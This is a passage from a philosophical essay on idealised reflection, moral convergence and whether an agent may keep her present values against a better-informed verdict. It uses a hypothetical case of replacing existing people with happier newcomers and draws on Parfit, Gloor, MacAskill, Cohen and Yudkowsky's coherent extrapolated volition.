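At some point she has to choose without copying anyone. Carlsmith calls such choices creative and says his view is closer to existentialism than idealisers usually admit. He acknowledges that the loop does not affect every version of idealising subjectivism. Desires can arise without a decision, so a theory based on what the informed agent would *desire* could give her an answer. But if those desires conflicted, she would have to choose again.

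He illustrates the alternative by imagining a ghost version of himself that can go anywhere in space and time and watch how different choices would turn out. This ghost is no cleverer than he is, and he trusts it a good deal. He then allows it to make copies, consult anyone who has ever lived, alter its own mind and build a whole civilisation. His trust fades as the ghosts become harder to understand. There is no particular moment at which they go wrong, and he doesn't think there has to be one; he can decide how far to follow them.

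This is a plausible account of how people use imaginary advisors, but it gives up part of what made idealisation attractive, because the agent's values would be open to correction only if she wanted them to be. If authority depends on her choice, she could ask each possible self what it thinks of replacement and then listen only to those that agree with her. Carlsmith says these choices need not be arbitrary, but admits he has no worked-out account of what would make them less arbitrary.

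A defender of idealisation could start from that admission. The agent probably has attitudes that count against picking her advisors by their conclusions. She may despise people who choose a doctor or a newspaper that way, and she may want her moral views to survive honest questioning. If so, listening only to advisors chosen this way would be a mistake by her own standards. The defender then doesn't have to claim that one part of the agent's mind must fix the procedure for the rest. The agent can use her way of reflecting and her other values to criticise each other, without testing everything at once. No attitude would be beyond criticism, and the process would stay connected to what she cares about now. It might not lead to a single result, but if every version of herself that she could take seriously thought some act was wrong, she would have good reason to think so too.

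The defender can also idealise in small steps, each approved by the previous self, instead of leaping to galaxy Joe. One reader of Carlsmith's essay suggested this approach. The agent might first correct her factual mistakes and get some rest, then decide what further improvements she wanted. Carlsmith agreed that it would be reasonable to defer to a self produced in this way, including about how to idealise further. Small, approved steps are not enough, though, since a person could approve each extra hour in an experience machine and end up spending her life there.

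On this more modest view, an idealised self has most authority when the agent can recognise its improvements as improvements. If it rejects her view of replacement because she misunderstood what the newcomers' lives would be like, it corrects her by a standard she already accepts. If it has become something like galaxy Joe and can only tell her that replacement is a little like happiness, she might still defer to it because she trusted each stage of the process that produced it. If she lacks that trust, the prediction alone that she would one day agree gives her no more reason to accept replacement than it gave Joe to give up the puppies, and an anti-realist cannot add that she is ignoring a moral fact.

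## What if different people or procedures reach different verdicts?

So far we have assumed that the Long Reflection reaches one verdict and that the agent has one idealised self. But two equally careful reflections on replacement might reach opposite conclusions, and ten billion people might reach many different ones. The agent would then have to decide which conclusions to give weight to, and whether the disagreement is a reason to give each of them less.

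### How the route can affect the outcome

Reflection is path-dependent if its conclusion depends on the order of events along the way, even among people who end up knowing the same things. The experiments with trolley cases found order effects after a minute or two of thought. Longer reflection might remove them, but in *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor mentions that it could also make them permanent, because a person's attachment to her moral principles might grow each time she brings them into line with everything she knows so far.

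A toy model shows how the order in which someone hears arguments could decide the replacement case. The agent starts undecided, at 0, and positive scores favour replacement. A good argument for the total view is worth +10, and an equally good argument for the claims of existing people is worth −10. She gives the first argument she hears its full weight, then adjusts her other views to fit, grows attached to the result, and gives the second argument only half its weight. She ends at +5 and accepts replacement if she hears the argument for the total view first, but ends at −5 and rejects it if she hears that argument second. In both cases she has heard both arguments and made no factual mistake.

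Reflection can vary in more than its order. Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their essay for Forethought, use the term "free parameters" for choices that people must make when they reflect because facts and logic don't settle them. A person has to decide how much weight to give her first intuitions relative to a theory's simplicity, what to do when her preferences conflict, whether consistency is always worth having, and how far she is willing to move from her starting point.

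Small differences in these settings can reverse a verdict. Suppose the agent gives the total view 9 out of 10 for simplicity and 5 for fit with her intuitions, and gives a view that protects existing people 4 for simplicity and 8 for fit. The protective view wins by 6.8 to 6.2 if simplicity gets 30% of the weight and fit gets the rest, but the total view wins by 6.6 to 6.4 if simplicity gets 40%.

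People who choose the same moral theory may still disagree about a lot. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both become classical utilitarians. They would also need to agree on what happiness is, what sizes and types of brain produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including ones nobody has had yet. Two such people might agree that happier new beings should replace everyone alive, but disagree about which beings would be happier.

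### Under-defined values

Gloor considers what would happen if the same person reflected on her values many times, with small changes to the setting or her method. She might end up with the same values each time. But she might also finish different runs confident in very different values, or still unable to decide. In that case her values are under-defined, meaning that even someone who knew everything about her could not identify one set of values as hers.

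This is different from not knowing what one values. If every run would lead the agent to reject replacement, her values on the question are settled, even if she can't yet predict the result. She couldn't learn from a single run which situation she was in, because she might come out completely sure that replacement is right when a slightly different run would have made her just as sure that it is wrong.

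Under-definedness is a matter of degree, and much of it is harmless. If the agent's runs differ over exactly how bad it is to kill people for the sake of happier newcomers, but all conclude that she shouldn't do it, she knows what to do. Gloor also sees nothing wrong with knowingly accepting that one's reflection may not settle everything. He is more concerned about people who avoid forming moral convictions because they assume there are right answers for them to find. If there are no such answers, they may end up with under-defined values by accident.

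Gloor compares doing good to being athletically fit. A marathon runner and a sprinter are both fit, and each can train hard for one kind of fitness without thinking the other has misunderstood what fitness is. If there are also several defensible ways to define doing good impartially, a person can commit to one while knowing that other thoughtful people will choose differently. Their disagreement would be evidence of a mistake if moral realism were true, but on his view it need not weaken an anti-realist's conviction. The comparison fits replacement less well, because replacement would involve killing people who chose differently.

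### The argument against convergence

Different verdicts might be common even though people today agree widely that health, wealth and freedom are good. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that careful reflection would extend this agreement, because these things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfied preferences will both want to cure a disease. As people become able to pursue their aims more precisely, these two will want increasingly different things. The first might work towards a state of uniform bliss in which people hardly have preferences at all.

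People have also done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who set out from the same place will still be close together after ten metres, whatever directions they choose, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. This comparison illustrates how moral views could diverge, but it gives no reason to expect that they will. If the ground sloped down towards one valley, longer walks could bring the walkers together. So the question is whether anything in ethics would similarly bring people's views together as they reflect for longer.

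Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would come to understand what makes the future good and be motivated to bring it about. They answer separately for moral realism and anti-realism.

If realism is true, they think people are more likely to reach the same correct beliefs but less likely to act on them. There is no particular reason to expect a moral truth that doesn't depend on what people want to match what they want, so it would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. How it would affect them depends on how moral belief relates to motivation. According to internalists, anyone who believes that an act is wrong is to some extent averse to it. People who expect morality to be demanding then have a motive not to learn what it requires, much as they may avoid lectures about giving to charity. According to externalists, a person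 can sincerely believe that an act is wrong without being any less inclined to do it, so a whole society could learn the moral truth and ignore it.

The weakest part of this argument is the step from moral truth being independent of us to its being alien to us. If present moral judgements are even roughly accurate, the truth should resemble some of them. If they have no connection to the truth, it is hard to see how a reflection that starts from them could find it, and then realism gives little reason to expect correct beliefs either. MacAskill prefers a version of realism in which goodness is found in experience, so the truth might appeal to anyone who had the right experiences. He and Moorhouse add that existing people may be incapable of the best experiences, just as a bat could not learn what human life is like and remain a bat. A defender of replacement would say the same about the newcomers'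 experiences.

The step about motivation is better, but it matters to someone who wants the future to go well, which a moral truth can't help with if nobody acts on it. The agent wants to know what to believe about replacement, and people can be reliable judges of a moral truth even if they are too selfish to act on it. She should worry more about the internalist case, because if people avoid unwelcome conclusions, their verdict partly reflects what they were willing to learn. Anyone whom replacement would kill has a strong motive not to discover that it is right, so a verdict against replacement is somewhat weaker evidence than it would otherwise be.

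If realism is false, there is less reason to expect agreement, because nothing independent of people leads them to the same conclusion. On the simplest subjectivism, what is good relative to a person is whatever she now prefers, so everyone would converge on the view that is right by her standards only if they came to share her present preferences. This won't happen, if only because each person cares more about her own hunger than a stranger's. Idealising subjectivists could hope that everyone's idealised preferences would match. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that this would require a procedure of idealisation that is correct for everyone, and that people who are suspicious of objective moral truths should be just as suspicious of that. If each person uses the procedure she favours, there is no reason to expect different people to choose the same settings for all the free parameters.

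Shared human nature might still lead people to the same verdict. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is far too weak for that, and compare the task to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack. But they are asking for agreement on a future close to the best possible, which would require matching answers to a great many questions, while the agent needs agreement only on replacement. If two people's reflections had a 90% chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions (an illustrative figure), they would agree on all 20 only about 12% of the time, but on replacement 90% of the time. Hardly anyone wants to be killed to make room for somebody else, and that may be enough to settle a question with two main answers.

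I think the anti-realist half of the argument is therefore a strong reason to doubt complete agreement but a weak reason to doubt agreement on any particular question. It also assumes that everyone would agree only if there were an independent truth or their starting points matched very closely, but Michael Smith, for example, thought that full rationality would lead everyone to agree.

The same doubt applies to Moorhouse and MacAskill's view that humans are unlikely to converge with each other without also converging with aliens or AI systems. If shared human preferences are too weak to produce agreement, then any agreement must come from something in the world or in the arguments, and other beings could respond to that too. This is plausible for the details of an ideal future, but less so for an aversion to being replaced, which may come from how humans evolved.

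### The case for convergence

A lot of moral disagreement may not be about basic values. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Other disagreements come from reasoning mistakes that people would admit if someone pointed them out. Correcting these errors would lead people to agree more, whether or not there are moral facts.

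However, correcting errors can also divide people who agree. One person might oppose replacing existing people with new ones because she expects the new people to be miserable, while her neighbour opposes it because he thinks existing people have a claim to their own lives. If both learned that the new people would be happy, only she would drop her objection. Removing inconsistencies can also divide people, since there is usually more than one way to do it. The woman in MacAskill's example who favoured her family could become consistent by caring less about them or by caring more about everyone else. So even if we knew how much factual and logical error present disputes contain, we would not know how much disagreement would remain once it was corrected.

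Derek Parfit was more hopeful. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that non-religious ethics was a very young subject, so nobody could yet tell whether people working on it would come to agree as mathematicians do, and high hopes were not irrational. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival traditions lead to the same principles. On his account, Kantians look for principles that everyone could rationally will everyone to accept, contractualists for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists for principles whose general acceptance would make things go best.

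He thought that if people would still disagree deeply about morality even if they knew the facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences, it would be hard to believe that any of them were responding to moral truths. So, as a realist, he needed to claim that nearly everyone would have similar enough moral beliefs in those conditions.

Replacement is a difficult test for Parfit's argument. If the total view is right about which outcomes are best, the principles that make things go best might permit replacement, but the people it would kill seem to have an excellent reason to reject those principles. Parfit thought that everyone could rationally choose such principles, even if they would lose a great deal. Someone who holds that existing people have a claim on their lives could deny this. Parfit's argument shows that moral traditions can be closer than they look, but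 the three traditions it starts from already agree on a good deal.

### What a split does to one verdict

Suppose the agent starts out 90% confident that replacement is wrong. She then runs her idealised reflection many times, and 70% of the runs favour replacement, 20% oppose it, and 10% reach no answer. The 70% is the chance that a run picked at random would favour replacement, which is not the same as the chance that replacement is right, so her new credence that it is right need not be 0.7.

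For a realist, the right credence depends on how reliable the runs are and whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose there are 100 runs, and each one that reaches an answer has an independent 60% chance of being right. Each run in favour then multiplies the odds that replacement is right by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each run against divides the odds by 1.5. With 50 more runs for than against, the odds go up by a factor of 1.5⁵⁰, or more than 600 million. The realist should then be practically certain that replacement is right, and a credence of 0.7 would be much too low.

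But these runs all come from one person, with the same upbringing and blind spots. A flaw in her could lead most runs to favour replacement even if it were wrong. In that case, a split like this might be only twice as likely if replacement is right as if it is wrong, which would raise her credence that it is right from 0.10 to 0.18. The same percentages are therefore compatible with very different credences, and to choose between them she has to judge how the runs' errors are related.

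Each run's verdict also leaves out the results of the other runs. A run that ended with 99% confidence in replacement did not take into account that a fifth of the others, which were just as careful, had come out against it. With that information, its confidence should probably have been lower. If the agent simply averaged the runs' final levels of confidence, the result would leave out these adjustments.

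The percentages also depend on which runs she includes. The 70% figure might come from an equal mix of runs that began among utilitarians, 90% of which favour replacement, and runs that began among defenders of rights, 50% of which do. The total would be 80% if three quarters of the runs had begun among utilitarians, and 60% if only a quarter had. She cannot work out which mix is correct from facts about replacement.

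An idealising subjectivist faces a deeper problem, because the 0.7 may not be a credence in anything. The agent's idealised selves disagree, and if none has a better claim than the others to be the real one, replacement is neither definitely right nor definitely wrong for her. Calling it 70% likely to be right for her would then be like calling a man with thinning hair 70% likely to be bald, when he is in fact a borderline case.

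She could follow her reflections only when they are unanimous. They are not unanimous about replacement, so this cautious rule would not support going ahead. But a few bad runs can prevent unanimity. If every sound run agreed, and each run had a 1% chance of going badly wrong and giving the opposite answer, 100 runs would be unanimous only about 37% of the time. She could require 95% agreement instead, though that threshold would be another free parameter. The rule also does not settle what to do when the runs disagree. Refusing replacement seems the natural default, but the runs do not agree on that either.

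Another rule is to weight each answer by its share of the runs, as though the shares were credences. As before, *G* is the moral gain from replacing people if it is right, and *L* is the moral loss if it is wrong. If the undecided runs get no weight, replacement comes out ahead when 0.7*G* is greater than 0.2*L*, so she would refuse only if the loss were more than 3.5 times the gain. This rule uses all the runs and gives no single run a veto. But it has every problem that comes with treating shares as credences, and it needs a common scale for gains and losses, which may not fit the moral views reached in the opposing runs. She also can't compromise by replacing seven people in ten, because that would still be mass murder under the opposing runs' verdict.

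Under a third rule, she falls back on her present values whenever her reflections disagree, so she refuses. This rule is hard to defend if realism is true, because she would be ignoring evidence about the truth. It is more attractive to an anti-realist, because if the facts about her don't settle the question, her own commitments seem at least as good a way to settle it as the chance of which run she lived through. But the rule becomes less plausible as the split becomes more lopsided. If 99 runs in 100 abandoned her present view, she could hardly say that reflection had left the question open. I would therefore use present values to choose among the answers that a substantial share of careful runs support, and in this case refusing is one of them.

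When people reach different verdicts, they may not have to choose between them. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a society where most people have fairly ordinary moral views and a minority are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its idea of a good world, and the utilitarians could have all the other galaxies within reach. Each side would get almost everything it wanted. A similar bargain would save everyone in the replacement case, because people who want vast numbers of happy newcomers could create them somewhere else. This works only if there is enough room and the supporters of replacement want more happiness, rather than the removal of less happy people. Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn that groups able to bargain can make threats, and that carrying out even a few could destroy much of the value of such deals.

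### When should one trust a majority?

A Long Reflection would involve many people, and Condorcet's jury theorem, proved in 1785, offers an argument for trusting their majority. The theorem applies to a group of judges who vote on a question with two possible answers, one of which is correct. If each judge is more likely than not to be right, and their errors are independent, the majority is more likely to be right than any one judge, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

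With 101 independent judges who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if each judge is right only 45% of the time, the majority is right about 16% of the time, and with 1,001 such judges that falls below 0.1%. A large group is therefore reassuring only if its members are better than chance on the question at hand. Throughout much of history, most people with a say in the matter accepted slavery, so consulting more of them would not have helped.

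Independence is just as important. Suppose the 101 judges belong to five schools of about equal size, and everyone votes with her school. There are then effectively only five judges, and if each school is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 68% of the time. A shared influence also makes the majority less reliable. Suppose all the judges are influenced by a founding text that has a 20% chance of being misleading on the question. Each judge is right 30% of the time if the text is misleading and 67.5% of the time if it isn't, which is still 60% overall. But the majority is right only about 80% of the time, even with ten billion judges, because it nearly always fails when the text is misleading.

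So the number of participants in a Long Reflection is a poor guide to how much the agent should trust it, and a few communities that had worked separately could give her better evidence. The theorem also applies only if one of the answers is correct. If moral anti-realism is true and people's idealised values differ, a majority for replacement may show only that more people have values that favour it.

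### Believing a verdict and complying with it

People sometimes have good reason to accept a collective decision they think is wrong. Suppose a town votes by 51 to 50 to turn a car park into a playground. If the voters judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority of one multiplies the odds in favour of the playground by only 1.5. An opponent who was 90% sure the playground was a mistake should still be about 86% sure. But she had an equal say, the town needs a single decision, and she would have expected the others to accept the result if she had won. In fairness, she should let the work go ahead.

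Conversely, a panel of foreign planners might convince her that the playground is a good idea without having any right to impose it. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw a related distinction between procedures that try to give everyone what they want and procedures that pool people's best guesses about which decision is right. They note that the two can produce very different results, and that people may vote just to show which group they belong to. Such a vote might still settle a dispute peacefully, but it would be poor evidence about morality.

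An anti-realist can accept these fairness reasons even if she thinks there is no moral truth for a vote to reveal. Gloor compares moral disagreement to politics, where people can be deeply committed to a party and still respect an election it loses. Someone who thinks several moral views are defensible has a particular reason not to cheat people who hold a different one.

Fairness can require the losing side of a vote to pay a tax or put up with a playground, but it does not seem to require anyone to comply with replacement. Under replacement, the people who voted against it would die, and the newcomers who benefit would have taken no part in the vote. Replacement by definition kills people without their consent, and a majority can't consent for the minority. The agent should therefore go along with such a verdict only if it gives her enough reason to believe that replacement is right, or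 at least to act as if it were.

### Acting only where wishes agree

When people's idealised wishes conflict, one could act only on the wishes they share. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposes something like this as an aim for a future superintelligent AI. Coherent extrapolated volition extends the idea of idealised values from one person to all of humanity. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and "had grown up farther together", to the extent that their wishes would then agree.

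Yudkowsky lists three things that should make one less willing to act on an extrapolated wish. Spread is how unpredictable the wish is. Muddle is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person now. Coherence means strong agreement between wishes that have little spread or muddle, with no strong opposition. This differs from a majority vote, because a strong, clear preference of 10% of people might count for more than a weak, muddled preference of 60%.

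Preventing something should also take less agreement than bringing about a specific outcome. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that people's very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. This would not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably would be a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He wants to keep options open where humanity's future wishes are unpredictable.

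The 70/20/10 split could describe spread, where each person's reflection is unpredictable and has a 70% chance of favouring replacement, or disagreement, where 70% of people reliably come to favour it and 20% reliably come to oppose it. Either way, these rules would count heavily against replacement because it is a specific, irreversible outcome with substantial opposition. They would count against it even more if its supporters, like galaxy Joe, could not explain its appeal to anyone now alive.

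This is close to the unanimity rule, but it considers how strong and clear people's wishes are, and it treats preventing an act differently from requiring it. It also tends to favour the status quo. A total utilitarian could complain that the possible newcomers lose an enormous amount of happiness because a minority objects.

Yudkowsky himself had come to doubt the rules by the time he published the essay, and he regarded them mainly as possible features of the society that might follow. He would still allow them in the starting procedure, but only if they did not make that procedure too hard to improve, because a rule that requires broad agreement is difficult to remove even if it is bad. He also thought that a sufficiently clear result might need to be able to rewrite the whole procedure, so the protection the rules give to existing people might not survive the first round.

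Under the proposal, somebody still has to decide whose wishes to extrapolate and how. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting points might lead to different results, each best by its own standard. He does not mind, as long as humanity ends up in "a Nice Place to Live". But people need some standard for judging whether a place is nice, and in the replacement case the results could differ on whether anyone now alive should live there.

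## May one keep a present value against a better-informed verdict?

Suppose the agent has made every check described so far. The reflection that endorsed replacement shows no sign of distortion, communities that worked separately reached the same verdict, and she has followed enough of the arguments to know that she can't refute them. She still recoils. The 0.9 she started with already includes her recoil as evidence, so she shouldn't count it again. But the recoil may also express a value that has some claim on her whether or not the reflection endorses it, either because the value is part of who she is or because of the people it concerns.

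### Binding a later self

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will automatically give the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the man asking as only "his corrupted later self". In middle age, he asks her to consent to revoking the document.

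Someone who has received a promise can normally release the person who made it. Clouded judgement is an exception, as when a smoker who made you promise not to give him cigarettes begs you for one. But the middle-aged Russian is sober and sane. Parfit thinks the Russian's wife could still reasonably feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man she married and may feel that this man no longer exists. On Parfit's view, a person's survival consists in physical and psychological connections, such as memories and intentions. These connections weaken over the years, so it can make sense to describe one life as a series of selves.

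Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts these premises for the sake of argument and thinks they undermine the example. If a self can bind only itself, the young man can't sign away land that a later self will inherit. The wife will also have changed after twenty years, so perhaps she is no longer the self who promised. Beck adds that if losing one's ideals is like dying, she is now a widow, and a document that requires the wife's consent gives her no say. Her husband also still has many of his old memories, traits and projects, and she made her promise to all of him, including the parts that have survived.

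The agent's idealised self, unlike the older Russian, never exists. It inherits nothing and loses nothing if she ignores it, so Beck's objection doesn't apply to it. But she can't dismiss it as easily as the young Russian dismisses his later self, because he expects corruption to cost him his ideals, whereas her idealised self has, by assumption, more information and fewer biases. She can say that anyone who accepts replacement isn't really her. This self would then lose any authority it has as a version of her, but it could still be right about replacement, as a stranger could.

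The participants in an actual Long Reflection would exist and would inherit the world. If people alive today built their values into institutions that nobody could change, they would treat those participants as the young Russian treats his older self, and Beck's objection would apply. Refusing to be replaced doesn't treat them this way, because later generations could still reconsider.

Parfit also discusses values that a person rejects now but expects to hold later. In an example he borrows from Thomas Nagel, a young man values sex, spontaneity and risk, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status and wealth. Should he avoid signing petitions that might embarrass his respectable future self? Parfit thinks the young man needn't give that self an equal say, provided he regards his values as more than preferences. In Parfit's view, a rational person gives priority to the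 values he now accepts over ones he finds contemptible.

But Parfit adds that someone who expects to grow wiser, and can predict a particular change of mind, has in effect already changed his mind. If he expects to grow less wise, like poets who make worse and worse selections from their own poems, he should give more weight to what he used to believe. The priority of present values therefore lets the agent keep her view only as long as she doesn't think the reflection was wiser about replacement. Parfit was torn, because it seems arrogant to assume that the best justified values are one's own, but it may be absurd to tell people not to value more what they value more.

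### Giving other selves a share

Richard Pettigrew proposes a compromise in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). When a choice may change someone's values, he argues, they should decide using a weighted average of the values they have at different times. The University of Bristol's description of his project compares this to combining climate scientists' judgements about future sea levels. Pettigrew says in LSE's *Dementia, decision making and changing selves* that Parfit's view of persons partly inspired his proposal.

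Suppose the young Russian rates giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 2, while his older self rates them at 1 and 8. With equal weights, giving it away scores 5.5 and keeping it scores 5. If the young self has less than about 47% of the weight, keeping it scores higher. The choice can therefore depend on the weights, so Pettigrew needs reasons for them. In Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says that future selves should count because the choice affects them, and that past selves may have a claim because they made sacrifices that put the present self where it is.

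Neither reason applies to a self that will never exist, since the choice doesn't affect it and it has sacrificed nothing. If the idealised self deserves weight, that must be because it is wiser, so the agent should take account of its opinion when she sets her credence instead of averaging its wishes with her own. Pettigrew's point about sacrifice might even support giving weight to present values in an actual Long Reflection. People alive today would give things up to make it possible, so perhaps the participants would owe some weight to what those people wanted, although generations are only loosely like the selves of one person.

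L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices can't be made by this sort of calculation. Someone who has never eaten durian can't learn what it tastes like from other people's descriptions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls gaining such knowledge an epistemic transformation, and calls a radical change in one's core values a personal transformation. Paul's main example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience*, is becoming a parent, which is both. A childless person can't imagine what parenthood would be like for her, and she can't just rely on her present values to judge it, because having a child may change them. Paul suggests that she could instead ask whether she wants to find out what that life would be like and who she would become.

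Cath, in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection*, replies that knowing what an experience is like comes in degrees. Someone who has looked after a baby nephew for a month knows something about parenthood, perhaps enough to decide sensibly whether to become a parent.

Much of this problem disappears when the other self is hypothetical, because the agent isn't choosing whether to become it. But she may fail to see the appeal of replacement because she lacks an experience the participants have had, and their descriptions might not make up for it. That is a reason not to dismiss the verdict too quickly, but only a weak reason to accept it. The experience might distort her judgement, as an experience machine could, and even a perfect understanding of the newcomers' lives would not settle whether anyone may kill to make room for them.

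Some of her recoil may be a reaction to the speed of the change. Brewer, in a working note, expects future changes in values to be good but is unsure about waving a wand to have them now. Brewer suggests that slow change is generally better, and that one can think changes in values are usually good without submitting to a particular process, but also allows that the unease might just be a bad intuition. An agent who hears the conclusion of ten thousand years of argument in an afternoon is in much the same position as someone holding the wand. She might object less if she had lived through the intermediate steps, so her discomfort may not all be about replacement.

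### Loyalty to what already exists

G. A. Cohen thought that people have reason to keep valuable things even when better substitutes are available. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) says that one can value something as the particular thing it is, or because of one's own relation to it, and not only for the amount of value in it. A parent who keeps a child's drawing may value it in both ways, and wouldn't swap it for a better drawing by somebody else's child. Cohen also briefly considers the idea that people should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to suit themselves.

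In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) distinguishes three ways to justify this intuition and favours an "object-affecting" one. A familiar, similar thought about people is that killing someone takes something away from her, whereas failing to create someone deprives nobody.

*Finding Oneself in the Other*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, points out that Cohen's bias is not absolute. On the earlier figures, existing people would each have 50 more units of well-being, and the newcomers would each have 80. The agent would refuse replacement if she gave each existing unit more than 1.6 times the weight of each new one. But if the newcomers would have 500 units each, she would have to give existing units more than 10 times the weight. Happy enough newcomers would outweigh any limited bias, yet most people don't think that killing the whole population would then become acceptable.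 Their objection to killing must rest on more than a preference for existing things. Cohen's argument may be more useful for explaining why someone might regret a peaceful replacement, in which a happier kind of being gradually took over as existing people died of old age.

A defender of the verdict will say that the participants have read Cohen too. How good this answer is depends on what the participants concluded. If they concluded only that replacement would produce the best outcome, the agent can agree and still refuse, because her ties to particular people may give her reasons that a ranking of outcomes leaves out. But if they concluded that replacement is right all things considered, they have weighed those reasons and found them too weak. She can still care about the people around her, but she can't claim that the participants overlooked those reasons.

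Bernard Williams (not the Williams who wrote about moral catastrophes) defended a broader loyalty in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He thought human beings matter more to us than other creatures do, though not from any cosmic point of view, and he saw nothing wrong with that. He imagined benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted aliens who understand human history well and conclude that they should remove us for the good of this part of the universe. If some humans agreed with the aliens, he thought, the only question left for them would be "Which side are you on?" Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) repeats the question for malevolent aliens who attack the Earth, a case in which almost anyone could answer it. The question is much harder when the aliens are wiser and kinder than we are, which is closer to the agent's position.

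However, the participants in the Long Reflection are human, and the newcomers might be too. Loyalty to humanity would then give her no reason to prefer existing people. She would need a narrower loyalty to people already alive, and someone could fairly ask why that group should come first. The teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")* raise the same difficulty for Williams's argument by asking which group loyalties are acceptable. They add that people who deny that humans are more important are also judging from a human point of view.

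Carlsmith mentions a friend who was distressed that his idealised self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, and who seemed to assume that he would then have to accept the villain's values. Carlsmith thinks the friend could reject those values, along with whatever parts of himself had produced them, even if every way of idealising him led to the same villain. This reassures a kind man who fears his idealised self, but a cruel man could use the same argument to stay cruel even if all his idealised selves were kind.

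### Could a slaveholder say the same?

A slaveholder in 1800 could have used most of these arguments, so if loyalty entitles the agent to keep her values, it seems to entitle him to keep his as well. He could have bound his heirs to his way of life, or said that he valued his society as the particular thing it was. He could have asked his neighbours which side they were on. If someone had told him that reflection would make him an abolitionist, he could have called that future self an alien.

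Julian Savulescu made the related complaint that Bernard Williams underestimated how much a preference for one's own species resembles racism and sexism. Christopher Grau's *A Sensible Speciesism?* defends Williams. Williams held that "it's a human being" works as a reason without further support, whereas defenders of racial or sexual privilege have usually felt the need to add a further claim, such as that the other group is less intelligent.

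One difference between the slaveholder and the agent is that actual slaveholders relied heavily on factual claims of this kind, which a reflection could have corrected. But we can imagine a slaveholder who believes none of these claims and simply puts his own kind first. He is the proper comparison, since the agent in the hard replacement case has made no factual mistake either.

The two also differ in how keeping their values affects other people. The slaveholder can live by his values only by using force against people who object. The agent forces no one, and her refusal leaves nobody alive worse off. A total utilitarian will say that her refusal deprives the newcomers of their whole lives, and that the slaveholder, too, had a theory about whose losses counted. The agent can reply that enslaved people existed and the newcomers do not. But she and the participants disagree partly about whether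 that difference matters morally.

Slaveholders lost wealth and standing when they gave up slavery, but under replacement the agent and everyone else would lose their lives. Many people think morality can't demand so great a sacrifice, even for a very good outcome. One can also argue that slaveholders were never entitled to what they lost, whereas people are entitled to their own lives. These too are moral claims, and a reflection that endorsed replacement must have rejected them or found them outweighed.

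No morally neutral rule seems to protect the agent's loyalty and exclude the slaveholder's. That is a serious problem if loyalty is supposed to let people ignore a verdict without asking whether their values are good, but less of one if loyalty is an ordinary moral reason, whose force depends on what one is loyal to and how it affects other people. Devotion to a friend might lead someone to sit with him in hospital or to help him cover up a crime. On this view, the agent has to claim that her loyalty is good, and if there are moral facts, she may be wrong about that. An anti-realist can avoid that worry, but she has to accept that a consistent slaveholder with no illusions may be making no mistake by his own standards, even though she can still try to stop him.

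The case for keeping a present value is therefore stronger when it leads someone to refuse to harm others than when it permits him to keep harming them. This favours the agent over the slaveholder, but it relies on distinguishing between harming people and failing to create them, and a total utilitarian rejects that distinction.

### How much to protect from reflection

Instead of deciding whether to keep a value after she hears the verdict, the agent could decide beforehand which of her values reflection may change. In *The "Moral Uncertainty" Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor describes a range of strategies from conservative to open-minded. At the conservative end, people protect the convictions they already have, and in the extreme case they no longer benefit from reflecting. At the open-minded end, they try to learn as much as possible before they form any convictions. A person can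 be conservative about some questions and open-minded about others.

Gloor thinks that neither extreme is best for everyone, and that both are a bad idea for the vast majority of people. Nobody can stay completely open-minded, because to produce an answer, a reflection must at some point stop treating every view as equally open. Even setting one up requires decisions, such as whom to consult and whether to alter one's own mind. If a person is qualified to make those decisions at the start, Gloor asks, why isn't she qualified to form some moral convictions then too? She may be better placed to judge a basic moral question than to design virtual-reality experiments to help her answer it. Someone who puts off all her convictions has already decided to trust the procedure more than her own intuitions, which may be right for some people and wrong for others.

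There are also good reasons to be open-minded. Moral views have changed enormously, and Gloor thinks that anyone with an incomplete grasp of the possible views should expect to learn a great deal. Such a person has little to lose by deferring. But if there is no single right answer, someone who has studied the main alternatives and found one she wants to live by could give up a conviction she cares about for the result of a procedure that might have turned out differently. In reply to a similar argument from Gloor, Carlsmith agreed that confidence in one's values seems to favour a more conservative approach, but he thought that very uncertain people might reasonably choose one too.

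The agent could protect only her refusal to kill people without their consent, and let reflection change everything else she thinks about population, including how good it is to create happy people. But a slaveholder could also protect a single conviction, so the agent would still need the moral arguments for protecting hers.

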